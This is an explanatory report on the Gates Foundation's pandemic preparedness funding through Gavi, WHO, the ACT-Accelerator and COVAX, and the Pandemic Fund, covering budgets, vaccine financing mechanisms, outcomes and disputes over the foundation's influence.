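# The Gates Foundation's pandemic preparedness funding through Gavi, the ACT-Accelerator, the Pandemic Fund and WHO

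## The foundation's money for vaccines, polio and WHO before COVID-19

The Gates Foundation is a private charity in Seattle that Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates formed in 2000 from earlier family foundations. It is the largest private foundation in global health and regularly funds pandemic preparedness, meaning the laboratories, field staff, vaccines and purchasing arrangements that a country needs before a dangerous outbreak starts.

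The foundation supports pandemic preparedness mainly by giving money to other institutions, several of which it helped to found or helps to govern. Before COVID-19, its main channels were Gavi, a public-private alliance that has helped lower-income countries buy and deliver vaccines since 2000, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN health agency. The ACT-Accelerator, a partnership to develop and share COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines, began in April 2020. The Pandemic Fund, a World Bank trust fund that gives preparedness grants to low- and middle-income countries, followed in 2022. Most of the foundation's money for Gavi and WHO went to children's vaccines and polio eradication. Some of the staff and equipment it paid for were later used against other diseases.

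### The budget, and what counts as preparedness

The Gates Foundation's *Foundation fact sheet* lists three goals, which are to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, control or eradicate deadly diseases, and help more people out of poverty. In 2025 the foundation provided US$8.47 billion in charitable support, its largest budget so far. The split below comes from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

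| Division | 2025 support (US$ million) | Lines that bear on outbreaks (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Global Development | 2,175 | Polio 749; Immunization 474; Emergency Response 21 |
| Global Health | 1,897 | Vaccine Development 189; Pneumonia & Pandemic Preparedness 148; Enterics, Diagnostics, Genomics & Epidemiology 138 |
| Gender Equality | 952 | – |
| Global Growth & Opportunity | 925 | – |
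| United States Program | 847 | – |
| Global Policy & Advocacy | 364 | – |
| Other charitable programs | 144 | – |
| Operating costs | 1,166 | – |

The foundation gives most of the money as grants. It also makes strategic investments, which are not included in the $8.47 billion, to bring private companies into work that the market would otherwise neglect. For both, it usually chooses the recipient and invites a proposal. The Gates Foundation's *Our funding* states that the foundation does not fund projects on health issues in high-income countries. A university in London can still receive a grant for work on disease in poorer countries.

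Pandemic preparedness shares a budget line with pneumonia, which came to $148 million in 2025, or 1.7% of the total. That figure is too high for preparedness alone. The Gates Foundation's *Queen Mary University of London* (2026) records a grant under this heading of $768,827 to study how severe pneumonia in infancy affects the lungs in later life. Its *London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine* (2025) records another, of $649,928, for work on infections that newborns catch in hospital. Separating out the pandemic work would mean reading the grants one by one. The foundation's *Committed Grants Database* lists 766 under this topic, and it omits contracts and investments.

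A wider count that adds polio, immunisation and emergency response to the shared line comes to about $1.4 billion, or 16% of the foundation's 2025 spending. Adding vaccine development and the line for diagnostics and genomics brings it to more than $1.7 billion, or a fifth. Whether the wider count is fair depends on how much of a polio laboratory's work one credits to other diseases. The foundation does not present the money this way. Its *Infectious Diseases* lists immunisation, HIV, malaria, polio and tuberculosis as core priorities, but not pandemics.

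### How Gavi turns a pledge into vaccines

The foundation has favoured infectious disease and working through international bodies from the beginning. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* reports that about 40% of the $9 billion the foundation gave to global health programmes between 1998 and 2007 went to supranational organisations, and that more than 97% of its disbursements were for infectious diseases.

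Gavi was created to address a market problem. In the late 1990s, childhood immunisation had stalled in the poorest countries, which could not afford new vaccines, so manufacturers had little reason to supply them. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025) recounts that at a World Bank summit in March 1998, a drug industry representative asked why companies should spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying even the existing vaccines for developing countries. A year later, a planning meeting proposed a global alliance to fix the problem.

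The Gates Foundation put up $750 million over five years, a sum without precedent in the field. Its founders wanted measurable results, and they did not want their money to replace what governments paid. The stated purpose, in the Gates Foundation's *The GAVI Campaign* (2021), was to buy new vaccines for children in 74 countries. (That record dates the grant to December 1999; other accounts give November 1999 or 2000 for the same money.)

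Since 2011, Gavi has held replenishments, fundraising rounds in which governments and foundations pledge money for a fixed number of years, so that Gavi knows how much it can promise. By Gavi's figures, the foundation gave more than $1.3 billion for 2011–2015 and $1.55 billion for 2016–2020. The foundation pledged again in the 2020 and 2025 rounds.

Countries then apply to Gavi, which sets an income ceiling. In 2026 the ceiling is a gross national income of $2,300 per person, and Gavi lists 56 countries as eligible. Independent experts judge whether the applicant can manage another vaccine on top of its existing programme. If they agree it can, Gavi pays for the doses and shipping.

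UNICEF, the UN children's agency, does most of the buying. Nearly all countries ask it to buy for them, so it can combine their orders and hold one tender among manufacturers whose vaccines meet WHO's quality standards. For the first ten years, these large, predictable orders lowered prices less than Gavi had hoped, and after 2011 Gavi began to add other inducements. In 2012 UNICEF prepaid part of an order for rotavirus vaccine, which protects against a severe form of diarrhoea, and extended the contracts to five years; the price fell by two-thirds. In 2013 an Indian manufacturer agreed to sell a five-in-one childhood vaccine at $1.19 a dose, against an average of $2.17 the year before, because Gavi guaranteed the volume. If UNICEF had given the guarantee itself, its rules would have required it to hold the cash for the whole contract at signing. The Gates Foundation had paid for technical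 help that brought the manufacturer into the market.

Gavi also tried an advance market commitment, which it would use again for COVID-19. In this arrangement, donors promise in advance to buy a vaccine on set terms, so that manufacturers will develop it and build the capacity to produce it. In 2009, five governments and the foundation committed $1.5 billion, including $50 million from the foundation, for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose and received another $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses.

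Recipient countries also pay part of the cost of their vaccines, and their share rises with their income. Gavi's *What is co-financing?* gives the rules in force since January 2026. The poorest countries pay a flat $0.20 a dose for most routine vaccines. Once a country's income passes the World Bank's low-income line, its contribution grows by 15% a year. When its income also passes Gavi's eligibility ceiling and it is paying at least 35% of the cost, its share rises to 100% over eight years, after which Gavi's financial support ends. Nineteen countries had completed this transition by 2022, though Angola and Timor-Leste have since become eligible again. Governments don't have to contribute to the cost of vaccines used in emergencies and outbreaks.

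All of this serves routine immunisation, but it also helps in a pandemic because the contracts, purchasing agent and delivery routes already exist when a new vaccine arrives.

### A vote at Gavi, earmarked grants at WHO

The foundation sits on the board that decides how Gavi spends its money. According to KFF, an American health policy organisation, the board has 28 members. Eighteen represent governments, agencies and other interests, nine serve as independent individuals, and the last is the chief executive, who has no vote. Donor governments hold five seats, recipient governments hold another five, and the foundation has one permanent seat. At the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, private foundations have to share a seat. The foundation's one vote in 27 gives it modest formal power, but it is also among Gavi's largest donors, helps gather the data behind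 Gavi's decisions, and finances some of the manufacturers that sell to Gavi.

Still, *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* finds an advantage in the arrangement, because the foundation has to state its views at Gavi in front of governments that can oppose them. The foundation has no vote at WHO, which is governed by member states, and the chapter warns that its grants there can bypass the process by which those states set priorities.

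WHO's dependence on grants has grown since the 1970s. Member states pay dues, known as assessed contributions, which WHO may spend as it sees fit. All other funding is voluntary, and most of it is earmarked, meaning WHO may spend it only on a purpose agreed with the donor. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) traces the shift from dues to voluntary funding. Dues made up three-quarters of WHO's revenue in the 1970s. Member states froze them in real terms in the early 1980s and stopped adjusting them even for inflation in 1993. Voluntary funding supplied 75% of the budget in 2010–11 and 88% in 2020–21.

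In *Who's leading WHO?* (BMJ Global Health, October 2025), Jonathan Kennedy and Riddhi Thakrar used the foundation's published record of more than 36,000 grants to sort those made to WHO between 2000 and 2024 by disease, health issue and activity. They found 640 grants worth $5.5 billion, 6.4% of the foundation's grantmaking in the period. Infectious diseases received 82.6% of the money and polio alone 58.9%, or $3.2 billion. More than half went to vaccine projects, a category that overlaps with polio. Strengthening health systems received $37.4 million and water and sanitation $11.8 million, according to BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio*. Non-communicable diseases, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide, received less than 1% of the money. Kennedy and Thakrar had earlier found, in *The Gates Foundation's grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022*,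 that all 535 grants they counted were earmarked.

They argue from these figures that earmarking skews WHO's priorities. Work that donors favour gets more money than it needs, while work that no large donor favours becomes what they call a "pocket of poverty" in the budget. The foundation supplied 9.5% of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, second only to the United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave WHO. The foundation also supplied 56.5% of WHO's funding for polio eradication in 2022 and 2023, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

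Defenders of the foundation's WHO funding argue that donors are filling a gap that governments left. A foundation spokesperson told CIDRAP that funding WHO is primarily the job of governments, and that the foundation hopes its own share will shrink. Kennedy and Thakrar largely agree about governments' responsibility, and blame member states for failing over four decades to raise their dues in line with WHO's needs. In 2022, member states agreed to raise dues from 16% of the core budget in 2020–21 to half by 2030–31.

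The two positions are compatible, and the figures do not show how much harm earmarking does. The study records where the foundation's money went, but it cannot establish that polio grants reduced WHO's spending on diabetes, since without them WHO might simply have had less money. The foundation can also give WHO little for a disease that it funds heavily through other channels. It gave WHO $296.9 million over 25 years for mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria, but spent $321 million on malaria through all channels in 2025 alone. The study also undercounts the foundation's support for WHO, because it leaves out money that reaches WHO indirectly, for instance through Gavi. It does show that WHO could not have moved the grants it counted to another purpose, however urgent, without the foundation's consent.

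### What polio money built

The polio grants are relevant to pandemics because finding polio requires disease surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data on illness in order to detect outbreaks. Most people infected with polio never become paralysed, so the virus can spread unseen. Health workers therefore report every child who develops sudden limp paralysis, whatever the cause, and send stool samples to a laboratory that tests for the virus. Supervisors check whether health workers are looking for cases by comparing their reports with the small, steady number that other illnesses are expected to cause. A district that reports no cases is probably missing some. Surveillance requires trained people, vehicles and laboratories in places that often have few of them.

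Nigeria had such a system when Ebola arrived. In 2012 it had declared polio a public health emergency and opened a national emergency operations centre, where government and outside partners worked under one chain of command with current data. Seven state centres followed, as *The role of polio emergency operations centers* describes. Recorded wild polio cases fell from 122 in 2012 to none in 2015, although undetected spread was discovered a year later.

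On 20 July 2014 a sick traveller flew from Liberia into Lagos, a city of about 21 million people. Nigeria quickly set up an Ebola centre modelled on its polio programme. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak — Nigeria, July–September 2014* reports that by late September staff had monitored 894 contacts in three states and identified 20 confirmed or probable cases, eight of them fatal. *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* reports about 18,500 face-to-face visits, roughly 21 per contact, or about one a day for the 21 days that symptoms can take to appear. Nigeria was free of the disease on 20 October.

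Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola*, attribute much of the speed of Nigeria's Ebola response to the polio programme, though they wrote largely from WHO offices that had a stake in it. It also helped that doctors recognised the first case quickly, whereas Ebola went undiagnosed for weeks in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Lagos State government took charge early, and private companies contributed. Nigeria's response is good evidence that polio staff and methods can be redirected to another disease within days, but weaker evidence of how many lives this saved. The foundation was also only one of the polio programme's funders.

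Building on the polio programme also carries a risk, because its funding will end when polio is eradicated. In May 2017 WHO's member states noted "with great concern" how far the organisation relied on polio funds, and asked for a plan to protect what those funds had paid for.

### Gates's warning in 2015

In March 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, Bill Gates argued in a TED talk and an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the world had no real system for responding to epidemics. Ebola had spread slowly because it does not travel through the air and its victims are usually too ill to move about. He said a virus without those limits was more likely than a war to kill more than ten million people in the coming decades, and that it might come from nature or from bioterrorism. He called for stronger health systems in poor countries, a reserve corps of medical staff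 who could deploy with military transport, regular simulations, and more research on vaccines and diagnostics.

The foundation's own money went mainly to surveillance and research. In May 2015 it committed up to $75 million to a network of sites in Africa and South Asia that investigates why children die. The network's laboratories and staff could also help in an epidemic. In January 2017 the foundation joined Norway, Germany, Japan and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, in launching the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. The foundation promised CEPI $100 million over five years, about a fifteenth of what it gave Gavi for 2016–2020. CEPI's first targets were Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus.

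## The ACT-Accelerator, 2020 to 2023

Before COVID-19, no international agreement covered the sharing of pandemic vaccines, except those for influenza. In the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, wealthy countries had bought up most of the supply. WHO, the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched the ACT-Accelerator on 24 April 2020 to prevent a repeat. The World Bank, Gavi, CEPI, the Wellcome Trust and other health bodies took part. The partnership was not a new organisation and could not give its members orders, so each agency kept its own board and budget and took on part of the work. The UN described the division of labour in September 2020:

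| Part | Led by | First target |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The Global Fund; FIND, a non-profit that works on diagnostics | 500 million tests by mid-2021 |
| Treatments | Unitaid, which funds access to new medicines; the Wellcome Trust | 245 million treatments within a year |
| Vaccines (COVAX) | CEPI, Gavi and WHO | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 |
| Health systems | The World Bank; the Global Fund | Help countries deliver the other three |

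The partners asked for $38 billion for 2020 and 2021 and had $3 billion by September 2020. Commitments reached $10.3 billion in February 2021, according to NextBillion's *G7 leaders commit US$4.3 billion to finance global equitable access*, and $18.9 billion by the end of October 2021, according to WHO's *Access to COVID-19 tools funding commitment tracker* (2022). By then the estimated cost had fallen to about $33 billion, leaving $14.3 billion unfunded. *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator* (2022), from Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the total a year later at $23.5 billion. Raising that amount, about 62% of the original request, took two and a half years.

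### What the foundation committed

Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates approved the Gates Foundation's first $5 million for COVID-19 on 23 January 2020. A week later WHO declared the outbreak a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), its formal signal that a coordinated international response is needed. By May the foundation had pledged just over $300 million. The foundation's *Collaborating against COVID-19* lists $100 million in February, $5 million for the Seattle area in March, $150 million in April and $50 million for Gavi in May.

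By December 2020 the total was $1.75 billion, including a new pledge of $250 million, according to the Gates Foundation's *Bill and Melinda Gates call for collaboration, continued innovation* (2020). The total included at-risk financing and money from existing programmes as well as new funding. In May 2022 the Gates Foundation (2022) put the total at more than $2 billion and promised up to $125 million more for health systems, disease surveillance and vaccine manufacturers in lower-income countries.

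The Gates Foundation reports that more than $770 million of the $2 billion was new funding. At least $315 million more came from other foundation programmes, whose grantees turned part of their work to COVID-19. The largest part, up to $920 million, came from the Strategic Investment Fund, which offers guarantees, forgivable loans and other financing in place of grants. In September 2020, the foundation gave two manufacturers volume guarantees covering 120 million rapid tests, and in return they capped the price at $5 each. A volume guarantee can cost the foundation nothing if enough buyers come forward, so its final spending could be a good deal lower than the $2 billion it committed.

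The breakdown does not show how much of the money went through the ACT-Accelerator, but the main items that can be traced come to about $500 million, a quarter of the total:

- $206 million for the COVAX AMC, the donor-funded part of COVAX that paid for lower-income countries' doses. The foundation had pledged $156 million by November 2020 and added $50 million in June 2021, as Science Africa reported.
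- $150 million in at-risk financing, paid through Gavi, for vaccine production at the Serum Institute of India.
- Up to $120 million for generic versions of molnupiravir, an antiviral pill that regulators had not yet authorised. The Gates Foundation (2021) wanted to shorten the usual delay of a year or more before a new drug reaches low-income countries, and worked with agencies in the treatments part of the partnership.
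- $20 million for CEPI's COVID-19 vaccine research.

Gavi gives a higher figure for the foundation's contribution to the COVAX AMC, $234 million. Most of the difference may be the $30 million the foundation set aside in 2021 to match private donations. Even by Gavi's figure, the foundation supplied only about 2% of the more than $12 billion the COVAX AMC raised.

### How the COVAX AMC worked

COVAX had 193 participants. Richer countries paid for their own doses, and donors paid for doses for 92 lower-income countries through the COVAX AMC, which Gavi ran. *The devil’s in the detail* describes the arrangement as a bargain in which richer governments would help pay for a global system in exchange for a claim on a wide range of vaccines, in case the ones they had ordered directly failed.

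Gavi used the donors' money to sign advance purchase agreements, contracts for vaccines still in development. It spread its orders over several candidates because some were likely to fail. Once a vaccine had passed its trials, WHO reviewed it for emergency use. Recipient governments drew up vaccination plans and accepted terms on who would be liable for injuries. A new compensation scheme covered people who suffered serious side effects. WHO and Gavi then divided the available doses among countries in proportion to population. The first aim was to cover 20% of each country's people, roughly the share who were health workers, elderly or otherwise at high risk. UNICEF bought and shipped the doses, as it does for Gavi's routine vaccines, and the 92 countries received this first share free.

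The most important supplier for those countries was the Serum Institute, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. The foundation had helped arrange the licence, and the $150 million it committed in August 2020 let the company begin large-scale production while the vaccine was still in trials. The first agreement covered up to 100 million doses, and the partners doubled that number in September.

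### Why the doses came late

COVAX's first doses reached India in January 2021, 39 days after high-income countries began vaccinating, and Ghana received 600,000 on 24 February. Low-income countries normally wait years for a new vaccine. Deliveries stayed small until the second half of 2021.

One reason was that rich countries had already signed their own contracts. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which Gavi's board commissioned from the consultancy Itad, found that COVAX's designers had expected this but not its scale. COVAX had hoped to shape the market through the size of its orders, but wealthy governments outbid it. African governments could not get vaccines at that stage even when they had the money, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*.

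Cash was also short when manufacturers were taking their first orders. Ravelo (2020) reported in *World leaders pledge $1B for ACT-Accelerator* that the COVAX AMC needed $2 billion by the end of 2020 to reserve doses and had about $700 million in late September. Many donor governments needed months to approve a payment. Norway's development minister said that late financing had slowed the response and cost lives, but Cooper and colleagues could not establish that the lack of cash strongly affected when Gavi signed its contracts, or that earlier contracts would have brought earlier deliveries.

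India's export restrictions did clearer damage. In April 2021, during a severe second wave, the Indian government in effect stopped vaccine exports, and COVAX lost its main source of doses for poorer countries. The Serum Institute's vaccine accounted for more than 80% of vaccinations in India that year, in a campaign that averted an estimated 3.6 million deaths, according to Gavi (2023). The foundation's investment therefore added to the world's supply, but neither the foundation nor Gavi could make a government allow exports in a crisis.

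Many countries also lacked the staff, refrigeration and transport to use the vaccines that did arrive. Gavi had expected others, notably the World Bank, to pay for delivery. When that money was slow to come, Gavi approved $775 million of its own in June 2021, but little of it had reached countries by the end of the year.

### Doses delivered and deaths averted

COVAX delivered just under 1 billion doses in 2021, less than half its target of 2 billion. The target consisted of 950 million doses for the 92 lower-income countries, up to 950 million for richer participants and up to 100 million for refugees and others in humanitarian emergencies. The lower-income countries received 833 million, or 88% of their share. Most of the shortfall was therefore in doses meant for richer countries, many of which had other suppliers.

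Most of the doses for poorer countries came in the last few months of 2021, after the delta variant had caused surges across Africa, so the annual total makes the year look better than it was. Low-income countries suffered most from the delay because they had few alternatives to COVAX, which supplied 79% of the doses they received that year. At the start of 2022, 34 of the 92 countries had vaccinated less than a tenth of their people.

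During 2022 the shortage turned into a surplus, and COVAX renegotiated contracts to avoid buying doses that nobody would use. By the time it closed on 31 December 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines from all suppliers prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide up to 8 December 2021, 7.4 million of them in COVAX AMC countries. Low-income countries accounted for only about 180,000. Researchers at Imperial College London fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to work out how readily the virus was spreading in each place over time. They then ran each epidemic again with the same underlying rate of spread but no vaccines, and compared the deaths. If every low-income country had vaccinated 20% of its people,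 as COVAX intended, vaccines would have prevented an estimated 45% more deaths in those countries.

The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Many governments would probably have tightened restrictions as deaths rose, which would make the true benefit smaller. The estimate also relies on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and in many poorer countries these are themselves modelled. When Watson and colleagues used only officially reported COVID-19 deaths, the estimate of deaths prevented fell to 14.4 million worldwide and about 20,000 in low-income countries. They treat the 14.4 million figure as a minimum because many deaths go unrecorded.

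A later study led by John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, estimated a much smaller benefit. It found that vaccination between 2020 and 2024 saved an estimated 14.8 million years of life, according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. Watson and colleagues had estimated that vaccines prevented more than 14.8 million deaths in the first year alone.

COVAX also commissioned Imperial to estimate its own share of the deaths averted. Gavi reports 857,000 deaths averted by late 2021 and more than 2.7 million by the end of 2022, by which time COVAX accounted for 75% of the deaths averted in low-income countries. These figures are subject to the model's uncertainty, and they are a weak guide to what countries would have done without COVAX, since some might have found doses elsewhere.

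### What the evaluators concluded

Norway and South Africa, which chaired the ACT-Accelerator's advisory council, commissioned an external evaluation in July 2022. Open Consultants had three months and drew on more than 100 interviews, 71 survey responses and 13 written submissions. Most survey respondents were satisfied with the partnership, but the evaluators concluded that the next pandemic would need a different model, and they judged COVAX too ambitious. They said that lower-income countries should have taken part from the start and that money should be ready on the first day of a pandemic. They also reported wide support for more vaccine manufacturing outside rich countries.

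Usher's *ACT-A* (2022), a report for *The Lancet*, called this a "devastating verdict". WHO (2022) welcomed the views of countries that had used the partnership's services and acknowledged the evaluation's limitations. WHO's *External Evaluation of the Access To COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A)* (2022) notes that the evaluators later corrected some factual errors. Such a quick evaluation is better evidence of how participants saw the partnership than of what another design would have achieved.

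Cooper and colleagues' review found that donors and industry in the global North drove the original design of COVAX without meaningfully involving the countries it was for. Gavi's staff had chosen to work this way to save time. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) finds that COVAX had become more collaborative and was working well by 2022, but did not fully achieve equitable access. This was partly because supply came late, but many countries also struggled to get doses to people, and demand had fallen by the time vaccines were plentiful.

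### The dispute over the foundation's influence

The foundation provided 2% of the COVAX AMC's funding, but its role was larger than that share suggests. It had helped launch the ACT-Accelerator, held a permanent seat on Gavi's board and had co-founded CEPI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021) traces COVAX to a conversation between the heads of Gavi and CEPI in a bar in Davos in January 2020.

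Critics object that a private funder helped steer a global emergency response without being accountable to the public. POLITICO's *How Bill Gates and Partners Used Their Clout*, an investigation with the German newspaper *Welt*, found that the foundation, Gavi, CEPI and the Wellcome Trust had spent almost $10 billion on COVID-19 with little scrutiny from governments. Queen Mary University of London's *How Bill Gates and his partners took over the global Covid response* quotes Sophie Harman, a professor of international politics, as saying that "No one's actually holding these actors to account."

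The best evidence of how the foundation gains influence comes from de Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton (2025), in *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries*. They counted at least 37 meetings between the foundation and British ministers or top officials from 2020 to 2023, eight of them with the prime minister. They also found 261 grants for advocacy and policy work in Britain, France and Germany since 2007, worth more than $400 million. Some of the grants paid for campaigns around Gavi's replenishments. They argue that this network aligns governments' aid spending with the foundation's priorities and weakens democratic control over it.

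Their records show that the foundation has unusual access and uses it to raise public money for the bodies it supports. Many governments already favoured vaccines, however, so they might have spent the money the same way without the foundation's efforts.

The same paper points to a problem in judging the foundation's work, which is that the foundation helps to pay many of the people best placed to assess it. Imperial College London, which produced the model of deaths averted, has received $338 million from the foundation, and Itad, which reviewed COVAX for Gavi, has received $7 million. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has also received grants. This does not mean the work is biased. Itad's review is often critical, and Watson and colleagues state that their funders, who included Gavi and the foundation, had no role in the study.

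The foundation replies that philanthropy should not take the place of government. It sees its role as moving quickly and taking risks that others will not. The Serum Institute deal fits that description, because the foundation committed the money when the COVAX AMC was still far short of what it needed. Governments also provided most of the COVAX AMC's funds. COVAX staff defended their top-down approach by saying that decisions could not wait, and Gavi points out that no other global scheme existed. These are good arguments for acting fast in 2020, but they do not explain why recipient countries had so little say in the design.

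The sharpest dispute was over whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) should let countries waive patents on COVID-19 products during the pandemic so that more manufacturers could make them. Bill Gates opposed a waiver, arguing that the shortage was of factories able to make safe vaccines and that each new production process needed careful checking. Chris Elias, a senior foundation official, doubted that a waiver would speed up supply and said he was not aware of the foundation trying to influence anyone's position on it, according to Health Policy Watch's *Patents are not main roadblock to expanding vaccine production*. But Gates defended patents to the US trade representative shortly before the United States backed a waiver in May 2021, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation reverses course on COVID-19 vaccine patents*.

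The day after the American announcement, the foundation said it supported "a narrow waiver during the pandemic". It later added that a waiver alone would not secure enough vaccine. Rohit Malpani, a board member of Unitaid, said the foundation's approach left poor people to rely on charity for something they had a right to.

The Serum Institute deal supports part of Gates's case, because it expanded production with AstraZeneca's consent and without a waiver. But it depended on a company willing to share its technology, and Cooper and colleagues found that COVAX as a whole put little effort into arranging more such transfers. The broad waiver never came into force, and in 2022 the WTO agreed to only a small change to one part of the rules, which one diplomat called "useless" in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who killed the vaccine waiver* (2022). Victor do Prado, a former senior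 WTO official, told the Bureau it was difficult to say whether a waiver would have raised production, but that it might have helped countries cooperate.

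## The Pandemic Fund and Gavi's emergency money, 2022 to 2025

COVAX had to raise money while COVID-19 was spreading. To avoid a repeat, governments created the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to pay for laboratories, surveillance and trained staff before an outbreak, and Gavi set money aside to buy vaccines in the first days of an emergency. The Gates Foundation has given the Pandemic Fund $15 million. Its latest pledge to Gavi is $1.6 billion, most of which will go to childhood vaccination.

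### Why the G20 asked for a fund

The Group of 20 (G20), a forum of major economies, asked the World Bank to host the Pandemic Fund, a trust fund devoted solely to preparing lower-income countries for pandemics. Other institutions did some of this work alongside their main tasks, but the fund argues that more immediate needs take priority there because preparedness may show no benefit for years. The World Bank established the fund in September 2022, and the G20 launched it two months later.

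The fund was meant to help close an estimated gap of $10.5 billion a year in preparedness funding, according to Devex's *How a new pandemic preparedness fund at the World Bank could work*. WHO and the World Bank had calculated the gap for the G20 in March 2022. They estimated that a working preparedness system would cost a total of $31.1 billion a year, with $26.4 billion for work within countries and $4.7 billion for regional and global work. After subtracting what governments and donors were already spending or could be expected to add, they found that at least $10.5 billion a year would have to come from new international funding.

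The estimate depends heavily on how much poorer governments can pay from their own budgets, so it is best read as a planning figure. Even so, the fund is small compared with the gap, since everything donors had pledged by June 2026 would cover it for less than four months.

### How a grant reaches a country

The fund awards money in rounds, each opening with a call for proposals. A government or regional body applies together with an implementing entity, which is an approved organization such as a development bank or UN agency. A technical advisory panel of outside experts assesses the proposals, and the governing board chooses among them. The World Bank, as trustee, then pays the implementing entity, which carries out the project with the country's ministries.

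India received one of the Pandemic Fund's first grants. The fund opened its first round in March 2023 with $300 million, and more than 100 countries reportedly asked for over $7 billion, according to KFF. India's animal husbandry ministry applied for help in detecting animal diseases that could spread to people. In July 2023 the board approved $25 million for laboratories, surveillance and data systems, with the Asian Development Bank as the lead implementing entity. The ministry launched the project in October 2024. India has also paid $22 million into the fund.

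Applicants have to show that money will also come from other sources. The fund counts money from the country's own budget as co-investment and money from international partners as co-financing. The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports $4.0 billion of co-investment and $6.1 billion of co-financing over its first three rounds, against $1.4 billion in grants. It says its grants "unlocked" this money, at more than seven dollars for every dollar granted, but some of those budgets and loans would probably have existed without the grants.

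### Three rounds and their results

The Pandemic Fund's first round gave $338 million to 19 projects. The second included $129 million that the board approved early, in September 2024, for ten countries facing mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. Together, the two rounds gave $885 million to 47 projects in 75 countries. The third round added about $500 million and 20 projects, bringing the number of countries to 128. Nearly half of all grant money has gone to sub-Saharan Africa.

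Money has moved slowly after approval. By the end of June 2025 the trustee had transferred $225 million of the $826 million approved for projects, or 27%, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025). Some delay is normal, since projects run for several years and the board had approved the second round only months earlier. WHO was to handle $397 million, nearly half of the total, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization another $163 million. Fees for implementing entities came to $59 million, which the fund includes in its $885 million of grants but not in its published operating costs of 0.45% of contributions.

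The results published so far are mostly about coordination. Of the 47 projects in the first two rounds, 44 reported that ministries and institutions were working together more closely, and 29 had set up arrangements for working across borders. These are plausible early steps, but the results are self-reported and do not show whether countries now detect outbreaks sooner.

### The foundation's $15 million

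The foundation was one of the Pandemic Fund's founding donors. It pledged $15 million and had paid all of it by June 2024 (World Bank, 2024). Its total contribution was the same a year later. In October 2024, a group of philanthropies announced plans for new pledges of at least $100 million (Pandemic Fund, 2024). By June 2025, the three foundations in the accounts (Gates, Rockefeller and Wellcome) had together paid only about $36 million since the fund began.

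Working out the foundation's share requires a reliable total, and published totals range from $2.1 billion to more than $3 billion. The main reason is that some count pledges and others count signed agreements. The World Bank's accounts separate the two:

| Donors' money at 30 June 2025 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Paid | 1,732 |
| Signed but not yet paid | 523 |
| Pledged but not signed | 417 |
| Total | 2,672 |

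The foundation had therefore provided 0.6% of the money pledged and 0.9% of the money paid. The fund's website gives a figure of $2.1 billion, close to the $2.255 billion in signed agreements. Its June 2026 figure is "nearly US$3 billion".

The United States pledged all of the unsigned money. It pledged $450 million in 2022, added $250 million in 2023, and paid the full $700 million. In July 2024 it announced a further contribution of up to $667 million, which the U.S. Treasury's *United States Announces Up to $667 Million Planned Contribution* (2024) described only as planned. Together these come to $1,367 million, but the World Bank lists American pledges of $1,117 million. The $250 million difference equals the 2023 pledge, so the 2024 announcement appears to have included that pledge again. Counting it twice would lift the fund's latest total above $3 billion.

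Donor governments and recipient governments each have nine seats on the Pandemic Fund's board. Civil society groups have two, and the foundations share one. The Gates Foundation therefore has less formal power there than at Gavi, where it has its own seat.

### What Gavi built after COVAX

Gavi created the First Response Fund in June 2024. The fund keeps up to $500 million available to buy vaccines for Gavi-eligible countries early in a pandemic or other major health emergency, according to VaccineNation's *Gavi funds APA for 500,000 MVA-BN doses for Africa*. *Bavarian Nordic to send 500,000 doses of mpox vaccine to Africa* (Abbott, 2024) ties the fund's use to WHO emergency declarations. Much of the money was left over from COVAX, which still had $1.9 billion in its pool for pandemic vaccines in July 2025, according to Gavi's *Financial update, including forecast* (2025).

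Gavi can also borrow, and in June 2025 development banks offered it $1.5 billion in credit for major outbreaks and other unexpected needs. This included an extension of a €1 billion facility at the European Investment Bank and a planned $500 million facility at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Gavi borrows against existing donor pledges, so the loans make money available sooner but do not increase the total. The loans can also cover ordinary needs. In July 2026 Gavi's board extended its access to up to €500 million from the European Investment Bank through the end of the year to keep immunisation programmes running.

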